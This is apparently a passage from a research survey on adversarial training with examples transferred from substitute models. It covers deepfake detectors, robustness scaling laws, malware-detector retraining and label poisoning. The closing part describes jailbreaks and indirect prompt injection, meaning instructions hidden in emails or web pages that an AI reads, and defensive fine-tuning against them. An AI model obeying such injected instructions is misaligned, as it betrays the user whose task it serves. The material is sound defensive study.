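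The table gives the average success rate of the three attacks. Serrano and colleagues divided the adversarial 20% equally among its sources, each of which is one attack run on one substitute. The shares below are based on reading "all substitutes" as all five detector architectures, including the target's own.

| Adversarial training examples | Share per source | Same model (C1) | Different model (C3) | Same model, new data (C5) | Different model, new data (C7) |
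|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own architecture | 20% | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, all substitutes | 4% | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| Three attacks, own architecture | 6.7% | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Three attacks, all substitutes | 1.3% | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On familiar data, adding substitutes to the three-attack mix cut the success rate of cross-model attacks from 20.1% to 6.2%, but raised that of same-model attacks from 1.1% to 5.2%. The same-model figure is an average over 15 combinations of detector and attack, and the success rate rose in 13 of them. The largest rises were for FGSM against the detector SRM, from 4.63% to 19.4%, and for FPBA against the detector SPSL, from 7.29% to 21.36%.

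Adding substitutes still lowers the average attack success rate if the attacker is equally likely to use any of the five architectures. The attacker's substitute then matches the target one time in five, so average success is 0.2 × 1.1% + 0.8 × 20.1% = 16.3% without the extra substitutes and 0.2 × 5.2% + 0.8 × 6.2% = 6.0% with them. If the attacker knows the target's architecture, only the same-model column matters, and the extra substitutes raise success from 1.1% to 5.2%.

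### Too much variety or too few examples?

The adversarial share stayed at 20%, so the rise in same-model success could come from the extra variety or from having fewer examples per source. In a training set of 100,000 images, the three-attack mix has 20,000 adversarial images, about 6,700 per attack, all crafted on the target's own architecture. Using three attacks on all five substitutes gives 15 sources with about 1,300 images each. The target's own architecture then supplies only 4,000 adversarial images, so weaker protection against it is hardly surprising.

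A defender could test which of the two explanations is right by training on the three-attack mix from the target's own architecture, with adversarial examples making up only 4% of the training set. Each source would then contribute 1.3% of the set, as it does with 15 sources. If same-model success rose to about 5%, dilution would explain the loss. If it stayed near 1%, the extra substitutes would be causing the loss, perhaps because the detector lacks the capacity to learn them all.

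Using all substitutes cut the share of PGD examples from the target's own architecture from 20% to 4%, yet average same-model attack success fell from 20.2% to 16.1%. Success varied widely by attack. A detector trained on its own architecture's PGD examples was fooled about 0.1% of the time by PGD, 31% by FGSM and 30% by FPBA. Extra substitutes could therefore lower the average by helping against FGSM and FPBA, even if protection against PGD became slightly worse. PubDef's robustness also held up with 24 substitutes, but its target was trained on as many adversarial images as clean ones.

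When all the substitutes are used in training, the target detector is trained on examples from every architecture in the test, so none of them is a held-out substitute. The fall in the cross-model figure from 20.1% to 6.2% shows that training on a substitute protects against new examples from that kind of substitute, but it doesn't show how well the detector would resist a sixth architecture.

The five detectors may also be unusually alike, because Serrano and colleagues trained them all on the same images. Mamede and colleagues used a larger collection that varied in training data, pretraining and architecture. PGD examples crafted on one of Serrano and colleagues' undefended detectors fooled the others 89.8% of the time on familiar data. In Mamede and colleagues' collection, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average at nearly the same ε, though the two studies also used different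 attacks and counting rules.

### Attacks left out of training

Training on more attacks clearly improved protection against those attacks. To see whether it also helped against unfamiliar ones, Serrano and colleagues trained detectors on two attacks and tested them on the third. Their detailed results for single attacks allow a comparison, here for the same-model case on familiar data:

| Attack left out | Success after training on one other attack | Success after training on both others |
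|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.6% (FGSM) or 52.3% (FPBA) | 29.7% |
| FGSM | 31.1% (PGD) or 32.1% (FPBA) | 29.7% |
| FPBA | 29.5% (PGD) or 43.4% (FGSM) | 35.7% |

Adding a second training attack helped a great deal against PGD but hardly at all against FGSM. Against FPBA, training on both PGD and FGSM worked less well than training on PGD alone. The share of adversarial examples was again fixed, so adding FGSM halved the number of PGD examples. Serrano and colleagues conclude that diversity tends to improve robustness against unseen attacks, but these figures clearly support this only for PGD.

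### New data removes most of the benefit

On Celeb-DF-V2, no mix in the main table lowered average attack success by more than 1.7 points, and most raised it. Adding substitute models to the three-attack mix reduced success from 59.1% to 57.3% when the attacker and defender used the same model, and from 60.8% to 57.0% when they used different ones. Both results were still worse than with no adversarial training. Training on FPBA alone gave the best results. Examples from the target's own architecture lowered same-model success from 53.0% to 47.5%, and examples from all substitutes lowered cross-model success from 55.8% to 48.9%.

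Performance on clean images did not reveal this. Serrano and colleagues measured clean performance with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image. On Celeb-DF-V2, AUC rose from 79.8% with no adversarial training to 82.9% with three attacks and all substitutes. On FaceForensics++, it fell only from 95.4% to 94.3%. A defender who tested clean images from both collections would probably have considered the retrained detector an improvement.

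Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfit to the adversarial patterns in their training data. The success rates on new data are also hard to interpret because they include images that the detector would have misclassified without an attack, and there must be many of these, since the clean AUC is about 80%. DUMBer counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

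The two summary measures sometimes give conflicting results on whether retraining helped. After training on PGD examples from the target's own architecture, same-model attack success on new data rose from 53.0% to 58.4%, but the average mitigation rate was +10.3%. After FPBA training, attack success fell to 47.5%, but the average mitigation rate was −4.4%.

The average mitigation rate can be positive even when the average attack success rate rises, because mitigation rate measures each change relative to its starting point. Suppose retraining cuts a weak attack's success rate from 20% to 5% and raises a strong attack's from 80% to 100%. The average success rate rises from 50% to 52.5%, but the mitigation rates are 75% and −25%, which average +25%. A defender who worries about strong attacks should therefore check each attack's success rate before trusting an average mitigation rate.

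### The attacker's substitutes had no defenses

In both studies, every test example came from an undefended substitute. In case C1, the attacker has an undefended version of the target but no access to the retrained network's gradients, so this is not a true white-box attack, although both studies call it one. A success rate of 1.1% in this case means that the detector resists examples generated from the version before retraining.

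An attacker could instead craft examples on an adversarially trained substitute. *Defense That Attacks* and other studies found that such examples transfer better to robust targets, so the success rates after retraining probably underestimate how often a well-prepared attacker would succeed. Averaging over substitutes lowers these rates further. Mamede and colleagues let the attacker choose the best source and attack for each image and did not exclude near-copies of the target. Success against undefended targets then averaged 96.37%, which is again an upper bound.

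### Intrusion detectors in cars and networks

An earlier experiment on cars shows a similar decline with mismatch. Marchiori and Conti (2024), in *CANEDERLI*, studied detectors that look for malicious messages on the network connecting a car's electronic components. They used data from three car models and three neural-network architectures. The table averages their F1 scores over the architectures:

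| Detector's training | Clean traffic | Attacker has same car data and architecture | One differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.997 | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.301 |
| Fine-tuned on fixed adversarial data | 0.434 | 0.972 | 0.798 | 0.677 |
| Online adversarial training | 0.995 | 0.919 | 0.782 | 0.655 |

Before retraining, the attacks did about the same damage whether or not the attacker's model matched the defender's. Retraining reduced the damage in every case, but by much more when the attacker's data and architecture matched the defender's. Online training did not close this gap, so training on fixed examples is not its only cause.

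The collapse on clean traffic after fine-tuning probably comes from training on adversarial samples with too few clean ones. The online method included clean traffic in every training batch and avoided the problem. In DUMBer, most of the strategies with fixed examples also avoided it by keeping 80% of the training set clean.

Testing with a single substitute can hide a defense's weakness to examples from other substitutes. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) studied detectors of malicious network traffic. An adversarially trained ensemble reduced the average attack success rate from 41% to 3% across eight attacks. However, all the adversarial examples came from one feed-forward network, so the 3% is weak evidence of how well the ensemble would resist examples from a different substitute.

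## How robustness grows with more training data, and where it levels off

Nearly all the evidence on how robustness grows with data comes from online adversarial training, and most of the tests are white-box. Findings about the clean images, such as how many distinct ones a network needs and which ones do harm, probably carry over to training on static examples from substitutes, because every adversarial example starts from a clean image. The accuracy figures and the predicted ceiling don't carry over, because the robustness of a target trained on static examples also depends on how closely the substitutes' examples resemble the future attacker's.

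### Why robustness takes more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains the need for extra data with a simple model. Each of two classes is a cloud of points with Gaussian noise, and the clouds have opposite centers. The learner has to estimate the centers from examples.

Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates. In each coordinate, the first class averages +1, the second averages −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner flips the signs of all examples from the second class, averages the training examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. After one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise of about 5, so it is mostly noise. Clean accuracy is already above 99.9%, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in a new input and largely cancels over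 10,000 coordinates.

Under attack, the noise no longer cancels. An attacker with ε = 0.5 moves every coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, noise included. Each coordinate adds 1 to the score on average and the attacker subtracts about 2, so the classifier gets almost every attacked input wrong. With ten training examples, the weights are less noisy, so the attacker subtracts only about 0.75 per coordinate, and accuracy under attack is above 99%.

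The gap widens as the number of coordinates, d, grows. At the highest noise level where one example is still enough for clean accuracy, robust accuracy requires a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. An input with 100 times as many coordinates therefore needs ten times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. The model explains why robustness needs more data, but it can't predict how much more is needed for photographs, because they don't follow its Gaussian distribution.

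The extra examples don't need human labels. In the same model, the classifier trained on one labelled example can label thousands of others almost perfectly, and averaging these newly labelled examples gives a robust classifier.

### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers added unlabelled photographs, and later added images from generative models. The table lists the results under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The first two rows come from a copy of the RobustBench ranking in *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, and the third comes from *Auto-ART* (2026).

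| Year | Extra training images | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | PreActResNet-18 | 58.50% |
| 2021 | Generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Generated by a better diffusion model | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |
| 2025 | 50 million generated | ViT-L/2, a vision transformer | 74.97% |

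Data accounts for only part of this rise. The two 2021 networks come from the same project, and the larger one is 7.6 points more robust.

The 2025 result comes from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, who also ran a cleaner test of the data. They trained a smaller transformer for a fixed number of steps and varied only the share of generated images in the mix. Accuracy here is under 40-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack:

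| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Training lasted 1,000 epochs. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as is usual on CIFAR-10, the network in the first row trained on each photograph 1,000 times, while the one in the last row trained on each of 50 million generated images about once. The same amount of training therefore gave 16.7 points more robust accuracy with new images than with repeated ones. More than half of that gain came from the first 20%. The difference between 90% and 100% is small enough to be due to chance.

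Adding ordinary training data without adversarial training helps much less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks had no perturbation limit and included colored masks laid over the image. The attack success rate was about 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in data. This may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more images also tended to be larger.

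Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned three networks with half of the training images masked. They chose the masks without reference to the target, so this is one of the few data experiments that resemble training on static examples. The networks learned to handle new mask shapes but not new colors. More images with the same masks would presumably not have helped with new colors.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

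Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far more data can take online adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They varied three things:

- the network, using eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters
- the number of generated training images, from 5 million to 100 million
- the quality of those images, using seven versions of three image generators

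They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and their generators ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Training used almost every image only once, so the results show the effect of new images rather than extra passes over the same ones. All training used ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255 and the TRADES loss.

The loss on test images closely followed

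$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither changes E. Image quality enters through B and E:

$$B = 9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E = 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

Worse images therefore increase the part of the loss that more data cannot remove and shrink the part that it can. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to four of the generators, and it accurately predicted the loss for two held-out generators. It fitted poorly when they included the generator with the worst images, so they also developed a second formula.

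They also found that robust accuracy under 40-step PGD falls almost linearly with the loss, at about 1.2575 − 0.7496L. Combining the two formulas gives the expected accuracy of the largest of the eight networks with the best generator. These figures are approximate because the published constants are rounded. Accuracy under AutoAttack is about one point lower.

| Generated images | Predicted robust accuracy |
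|---|---|
| 10 million | 65% |
| 100 million | 71% |
| 1 billion | 74% |
| 10 billion | 76% |
| Unlimited | 79% |
| Unlimited, with an unlimited network | 84% |

Each tenfold increase in images removes 41% of the remaining data term, so the first increase adds almost six points of accuracy, the second about three and the third two. The often-quoted plateau of 90% is higher than all of these figures because it assumes an unlimited network and unlimited images of perfect quality (FID = 0). Under those assumptions, the remaining loss is 0.48 and the accuracy is 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or about 90%.

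The second formula fits all seven generators. It replaces the data term with

$$\left(\frac{7000}{D} + (0.007\,\text{FID})^{2.7}\right)^{0.22}$$

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the defender adds images, while the second depends only on image quality. Once the two terms are equal, quality limits robustness more than quantity does. They become equal at roughly a billion images with the best generator, about 30 million at an FID of 6.79, and about 4 million at an FID of 14.26, which is fewer than the smallest dataset in the experiment. Robustness can therefore level off with hundreds of times fewer images when the images are mediocre than when they are good.

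This formula also gives lower ceilings, of about 79% with the best generator and 87% with perfect images. The two formulas fit the experiments about equally well where they overlap, so the plateau is uncertain by at least a few points.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the laws to choose new training settings. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same computation, a network less than a third of that size, trained on more images, reached 71.59%. Their largest run reached 73.71%. Going much further this way is impractical, since they estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 data-center chips.

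### How people do on the same images

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues had three people classify the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%.

They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because neither the people nor GPT-4 could reliably recognize the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a dog in a picture labelled "horse". Invalid images account for 7.3 points of the network's 26.3% error rate, and images that people can still recognize account for the other 19.0.

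The match between human accuracy and the predicted plateau is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three people belonged to the research team and the second formula puts the plateau at 87%. But the invalid images are a real problem, and attacks used in training can produce them too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A defender who crafts examples on robust substitutes should therefore check a sample of those examples, since some may train the target on a wrong label.

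### Has the prediction held?

So far, robustness has grown as slowly as the scaling laws predicted. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The most robust has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.6 points above the 2024 result. It uses the same WideResNet-94-16 architecture as the 2024 network and adds a technique called MeanSparse. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended network.

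The plateau remains untested, because the record is still almost 15 points below it. The record is much closer to the ceiling for images that generators could produce in 2024, which is 79% under one formula and 84% under the other.

Architecture may also affect how robustness grows with data. Wu and colleagues trained a large transformer on a sixth as many distinct generated images as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, and it was 1.3 points more robust. The scaling laws describe only WideResNets, and nobody has fitted the same formulas to transformers. A better architecture could raise the maximum robustness for a given dataset, though it couldn't make an invalid image match its label.

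Diffusion models may also be useful for more than generating training images. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers on generated images and also pushed the classifiers' internal features towards those of the diffusion model. This consistently improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without requiring extra images.

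### When more passes lower robustness

Repeating the same images during adversarial training can reduce robustness. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) drew attention to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as training continues, even though the training loss keeps improving. Clean accuracy stays stable, so a defender who tracks only clean accuracy or the training loss will miss the decline.

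*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* traces much of the decline to a minority of images. It ranks CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassifies them during training. After 100 epochs, when training switched to smaller steps, the network started to fit the 10,000 hardest images and robust accuracy on test images fell rapidly. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images didn't change. The decline was steeper with a larger ε and only slight in ordinary training.

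The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the highest robust accuracy on validation images. Huang and colleagues consider generated images arguably the most effective remedy so far. Wu and colleagues used 50 million generated images without early stopping, and longer training still helped. Their smaller transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.31% to 72.52% when they extended training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs.

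Static examples could make robust overfitting worse, because the target is trained repeatedly on the same alterations as well as the same images. PubDef's small gains from storing several versions of each image suggest that varying the alterations helps a little but can't replace new images.

### Attacking only part of the data

Crafting adversarial examples takes most of the compute in adversarial training, so training would be faster if only some images needed them. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, split the training set in two, attacking the images in one part throughout training and always leaving the other part clean. By contrast, when half of every batch is made adversarial, the network eventually trains on an attacked version of every image.

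Robustness spread to images that the network had never seen under attack. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the cat pictures in CIFAR-10 during training, robust accuracy on the other nine classes was 37.8%, compared with almost 0% without adversarial training. Attacking only the cars gave 17.1%. Attacking classes that are hard to tell apart generally protected the rest more, and attacking cats protected even trucks better than attacking cars did.

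Losch and colleagues found that attacking half of the training images brought robust accuracy close to that of full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They also trained a network on one dataset, froze most of it, and trained a new final classifier for another dataset. In that setting, attacking 30% of the first dataset's images nearly matched full adversarial training, provided that the attacked images counted for more in the loss. The 50% figure is the relevant one for a defender who trains and deploys on the same task.

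Random selection worked about as well as choosing the hardest images first, while choosing the easiest first was clearly worse. This suggests that a defender with substitutes could craft examples from a random half of the images and use the saved computation on another substitute or on new images. However, these experiments always used attacks computed on the current target, and nobody has tested this approach with static examples.

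### Do hard examples help or hurt?

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about hard images. It removed 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images altogether:

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| The 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| The 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

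The proposed explanation is that the network can only memorize the hardest images under attack, without learning anything from them that generalizes. A network with the 5,000 hardest images in its training set classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while one trained without them got almost none right. Adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gave 8.68% robust accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Ordinary training on the same images gave 77.60% clean accuracy.

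Differences in method help reconcile the two studies. Losch and colleagues kept the unselected images as clean training data, while the later study deleted them. Losch and colleagues also stopped training at the peak of robust accuracy, which probably avoided much of the late memorization. They compared the hardest images with the easiest, so a benefit from moderately hard images would fit both sets of results.

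Removing hard images raised robust accuracy until about 20% of the images were gone, then lowered it. The turning point depended on ε. The study therefore recommends keeping the hard images but making their labels less certain, in proportion to the images' difficulty.

These results are another reason not to train only on the transferred examples that fool the most models, because the images they were made from are probably among the hardest in the training set.

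### A geometric account of the remaining gap

Invalid images and memorization explain only part of the gap. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli look for the rest of the explanation in the inputs that a network confidently assigns to each class (*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, 2026). For "cat", these include every possible image that the network classifies as a cat with probability above 90%, whether or not it looks like one.

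To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network classifies the image with high confidence. They then estimate the number of directions in which the samples vary substantially. This number is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for real photographs of one class.

A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change to the image is enough to reach it. Salvatore and colleagues calculate this distance for ellipsoids placed at random in the space of CIFAR-10 images. The average squared distance from a random image is about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions and about 50 for one with all 3,072. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets that lay farther from random images.

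They conclude that robustness requires shrinking these sets to roughly the dimension of human concepts. However, the evidence is a correlation, and part of it may come from the sampling method. An undefended network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so the samples are still mostly noise and vary in almost every direction. The network's vulnerability may therefore cause the high dimension, rather than the other way around.

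If the account is right, it would help explain why robustness improves so slowly with more data. Adversarial training corrects the network only within ε of its training images, and even 300 million images cover only a tiny part of the space in which it can be confidently wrong. Transferred examples have the same limitation, because they also stay within ε of real or generated images. Testing the idea would require a training method that lowers the dimension directly, and none of the 18 networks used one.

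## Repeated rounds of attack and retraining in malware detectors and language models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers retrain the target and then attack it with examples from substitutes that haven't changed. A real attacker can adapt the attack to the retrained target, and the defender can then retrain again. Studies of malware detectors and language models have measured parts of this cycle, and their results range from near-total failure to steady improvement.

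### Malware detectors against a retrained generator

In *Mal-D2GAN*, Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025) let the attacker respond once. They used 20,000 Windows programs, 70% of them malicious, and described each one by 160 features recording its calls to system functions. A neural network called the generator alters the features of malicious programs so that a detector classifies them as harmless. It learns from a substitute trained on the detector's classifications, much as Papernot and colleagues did with the MetaMind service. Hoang and colleagues compared their generator, Mal-D2GAN, with two earlier ones, Mal-LSGAN and MalGAN.

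They retrained five detectors on the altered samples until every detector caught 100% of them. Then they retrained each generator against the updated detectors. Each cell below gives the share of adversarial samples detected in the original attack, before any retraining, and then the share detected after both sides had retrained:

| Detector | Mal-D2GAN | Mal-LSGAN | MalGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.38%, then 0.29% | 20.59%, then 100% | 31.80%, then 16.96% |
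| Decision tree | 0.10%, then 0.88% | 1.20%, then 20.07% | 6.33%, then 36.90% |
| AdaBoost | 0.00%, then 0.00% | 13.99%, then 14.37% | 15.93%, then 20.72% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.18%, then 0.00% | 14.07%, then 100% | 51.33%, then 43.61% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.16%, then 14.66% | 0.95%, then 11.14% | 61.31%, then 87.29% |
| Average | 0.6%, then 3.2% | 10.2%, then 49.1% | 33.3%, then 41.1% |

Retraining achieved almost nothing against Mal-D2GAN. The random forest caught all of the old samples but only 0.29% of the new ones, less than it caught at the start. Against MalGAN, three detectors improved and two got worse. The large average gain against Mal-LSGAN comes mostly from two detectors that caught every sample. Mal-LSGAN still evaded the other three at least 80% of the time, so the generator's training may have failed against those two. The before-and-after comparison is also approximate,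 because Hoang and colleagues don't state whether the final test used the same programs as the first.

These samples are altered lists of features, and nobody turned them into working programs. A real attacker has to keep the malware working, which rules out some changes, so the detection rates may be too pessimistic. The experiment also stops after the attacker's first response. Hoang and colleagues cite an Android study in which a generator called AAGAN fooled detectors 99% of the time at first and 89% of the time after five rounds of retraining.

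An attacker's substitute can work even when it is quite a poor copy of the detector. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the outputs of a random forest that detects malware. The network was 74% accurate, compared with 88% for the forest. The forest misclassified up to 52.9% of FGSM examples crafted on the network, but only up to 45.2% of PGD examples, so the one-step attack, FGSM, again transferred better. Both rates include the roughly 12% of inputs that the forest misclassifies without an attack. These attacks also changed features, not files.

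### What Gmail did about transferred attacks

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file, so that it can send the file to the right malware scanner. Google had published the model's parameters, so anyone could run a white-box attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* examines how much protection Google would gain by deploying a different, secret model. The tests used 1,130 files of 113 types and measured an attack by the number of bytes it changed.

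When the attack changed ten bytes, it succeeded about 90% of the time on the public model, and 35% of its examples transferred to a copy retrained from a different random seed. Using a different architecture, or hiding which parts of a file the model reads, reduced transfer further. In each case, though, an attacker could raise the success rate by training more substitutes. When the defender hid which bytes the model reads, attackers with up to 4,096 substitutes succeeded more than 90% of the time. This fits the scaling law that Liu and colleagues found for images.

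The study then tried a simple version of the retraining loop, with the public model as the only substitute. At each training step, it crafted examples on the public model and trained the private model on a mix of those and clean files. This made the private model more robust to small changes, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training examples did still succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Allowing more byte changes in training lowered accuracy on clean files, from 99% with no adversarial examples to 97% with ten-byte changes and below 90% with fifteen-byte changes. Gmail handles so many files that even a small drop affects a large number of users. An attacker could also apply the same training to their own substitutes, so the study didn't pursue this defense.

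Google instead deployed a defense that adds no adversarial data. Before the network reads a file, one round of the encryption algorithm AES scrambles the bytes with a secret key. The network learns to recognize file types from the scrambled bytes. Substitutes trained with other keys learn different patterns, so examples crafted on them rarely transfer. The test of this transfer gave the attacker 512 substitutes. Against this defense, an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. Scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file. One round has little effect on accuracy, but more rounds reduce it significantly.

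The protection ends if the attacker obtains the key and the parameters, and random changes to many bytes still cause errors. The method may also not work for other tasks. The study suggests that scrambling does little harm here because file types differ so much, and photographs or programs of a single type may not have patterns that survive it. Google's engineers chose to make the attacker's substitutes less like the target rather than use adversarial training, which would have meant adding more examples from those substitutes.

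### Fifty varied samples or five hundred

A defender can also try to anticipate attacks by training on variants that don't exist yet. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) tested this on new malware families, where only a few samples are available. The detector was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. For each of 57 families, Rullo trained it on five of the family's samples and all samples from the other families, then tested it on the family's ten most recent samples. MalConv detected 510 of the 570 test samples and missed at least one in 23 families.

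For those families, Phantomware generates synthetic samples by taking the detector network's internal representations of harmless programs and shifting them towards the target family. The resulting samples don't correspond to any program. Rullo then retrained the network's final layer on 2,000 real samples and 50 synthetic ones. Detection rose from 510 to 558 of the 570 samples, with improvements in 20 of the 23 families. The false-positive rate (the share of harmless programs flagged) rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%.

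Training with 500 synthetic samples worked about as well as training with 50. Each training step used 64 synthetic samples for every 128 real ones, so if Rullo kept those settings, only the number of distinct synthetic samples changed. This makes the comparison a fairly clean test of saturation. Robustness stopped improving somewhere below 500 samples, at least for samples produced by this method.

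The same study retrained MalConv on adversarial malware from 11 attacks. For a family called Vflooder, the number of samples was a poor guide to their value:

| Adversarial samples used in retraining | Number of samples | Vflooder test samples detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| The most useful small set, from one attack | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| The largest set, from one attack | 49 | 4 of 10 |
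| Three weak sets combined, including the largest | 55 | 4 of 10 |

Rullo concludes that the diversity of the attack samples matters more than their number. In a two-dimensional map of the network's internal space, the samples from the useful attacks lay farther from the original malware, while those from the largest set were bunched together. The explanation is plausible, but Rullo found this pattern after seeing the results, and the test used only ten samples from one family. A stronger test would choose sets by diversity in advance, then compare the retrained detectors.

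Retraining on samples from all 11 attacks was about as effective as Phantomware, except in five families where Phantomware did better. False positives exceeded 10% in three families. Crafting the samples took about 655 minutes per family, compared with about six minutes for Phantomware.

The detectors retrained with Phantomware also caught 1,886 of 1,961 adversarial samples, or 96%. But the attacks had targeted the original MalConv, so this is the same kind of test in which Hoang and colleagues' retrained detectors caught 100% of samples before the generator adapted. Testing a defense only against familiar attacks is not unusual. Rullo points to EXE-scanner, an add-on detector that raised detection from 91% to over 97% when the training and test samples came from the same attacks.

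### Adversarial samples with the wrong label

The retraining loop relies on every adversarial example keeping its correct label. This is easy to ensure when the defender crafts the examples from labelled images. Anti-malware companies also collect samples from the outside world, and may use an existing detector to label them. Any adversarial sample that fools this detector then enters the training data labelled as harmless.

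In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used existing tools to produce adversarial versions of real malware, then added them to the training data of a detector based on decision trees. They varied the share of training data that was adversarial from 0.1% to 20%, and the share of adversarial samples with the wrong label from 0% to 100%. They trained 99 detectors for each of two datasets, one organized by malware family and the other by type, such as spyware.

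On the family dataset, 26.1% of adversarial samples evaded the detector before the experiment. When mislabeled adversarial samples made up 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate rose to 92.8%. The detector's F1 score on ordinary test data was 0.9960 both before and after, so it did not reflect the increase in evasion.

The same samples improved the detector when their labels were mostly right. On the family dataset, adding them generally reduced evasion if at most 10% had the wrong label and increased it if at least 20% did. The type dataset tolerated more errors. Evasion there started at 72.9% and fell when up to 20% of the labels were wrong, and in some cases when 30% were. Adding more adversarial samples helped further when few labels were wrong but made the detector worse when many were, and the defender may not know the labelling error rate.

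Examples that fool many models are useful training data if the defender knows their correct labels, but if another detector supplies the labels, the transfer rate to that detector is also the rate of labelling errors. Košťál and Jureček cite tests in which one attack tool evaded its target detector 53.84% of the time, a second detector 11.41% and commercial antivirus products 2.31% on average. Labels from a strong commercial product may therefore be accurate enough, but some antivirus products were highly vulnerable in Košťál and Jureček's own tests.

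The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% may be larger than most defenders would see. The family dataset has little variety, and a detector trained on it found only 27.5% of the malware in the type dataset. The adversarial test samples also came from the same tools as the training samples, so the improvements with correct labels don't show how the detector would handle a new tool. Even so, the type dataset showed the same overall pattern, and checking the labels of a small adversarial set takes little work compared with the damage wrong labels can do.

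### Training one language model on prompts found with another

For a language model, the adversarial example is usually text. It may be a jailbreak that the user types, or an instruction hidden in material that the model reads while working for the user, such as an email or a web page. Hiding instructions this way is called indirect prompt injection. Prompts that work on one model can also work on others, so a defender can follow the same retraining loop as with images. The defender looks for prompts that make substitute models misbehave and pairs each one with the response the target should give. The target should usually refuse a jailbreak, and it should ignore a hidden instruction and finish the user's task. The defender then fine-tunes the target on these pairs, mixed with ordinary requests and good answers.

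Because the prompts are plain text, the defender can reuse one collection for any number of models. The collection is still static, so it has all the limits of static adversarial examples. There is also no simple equivalent of ε, because an attacker can reword a prompt completely and keep its purpose. This makes it harder to say which attacks the collection covers. Helm and colleagues found that defenses can also carry over between models.

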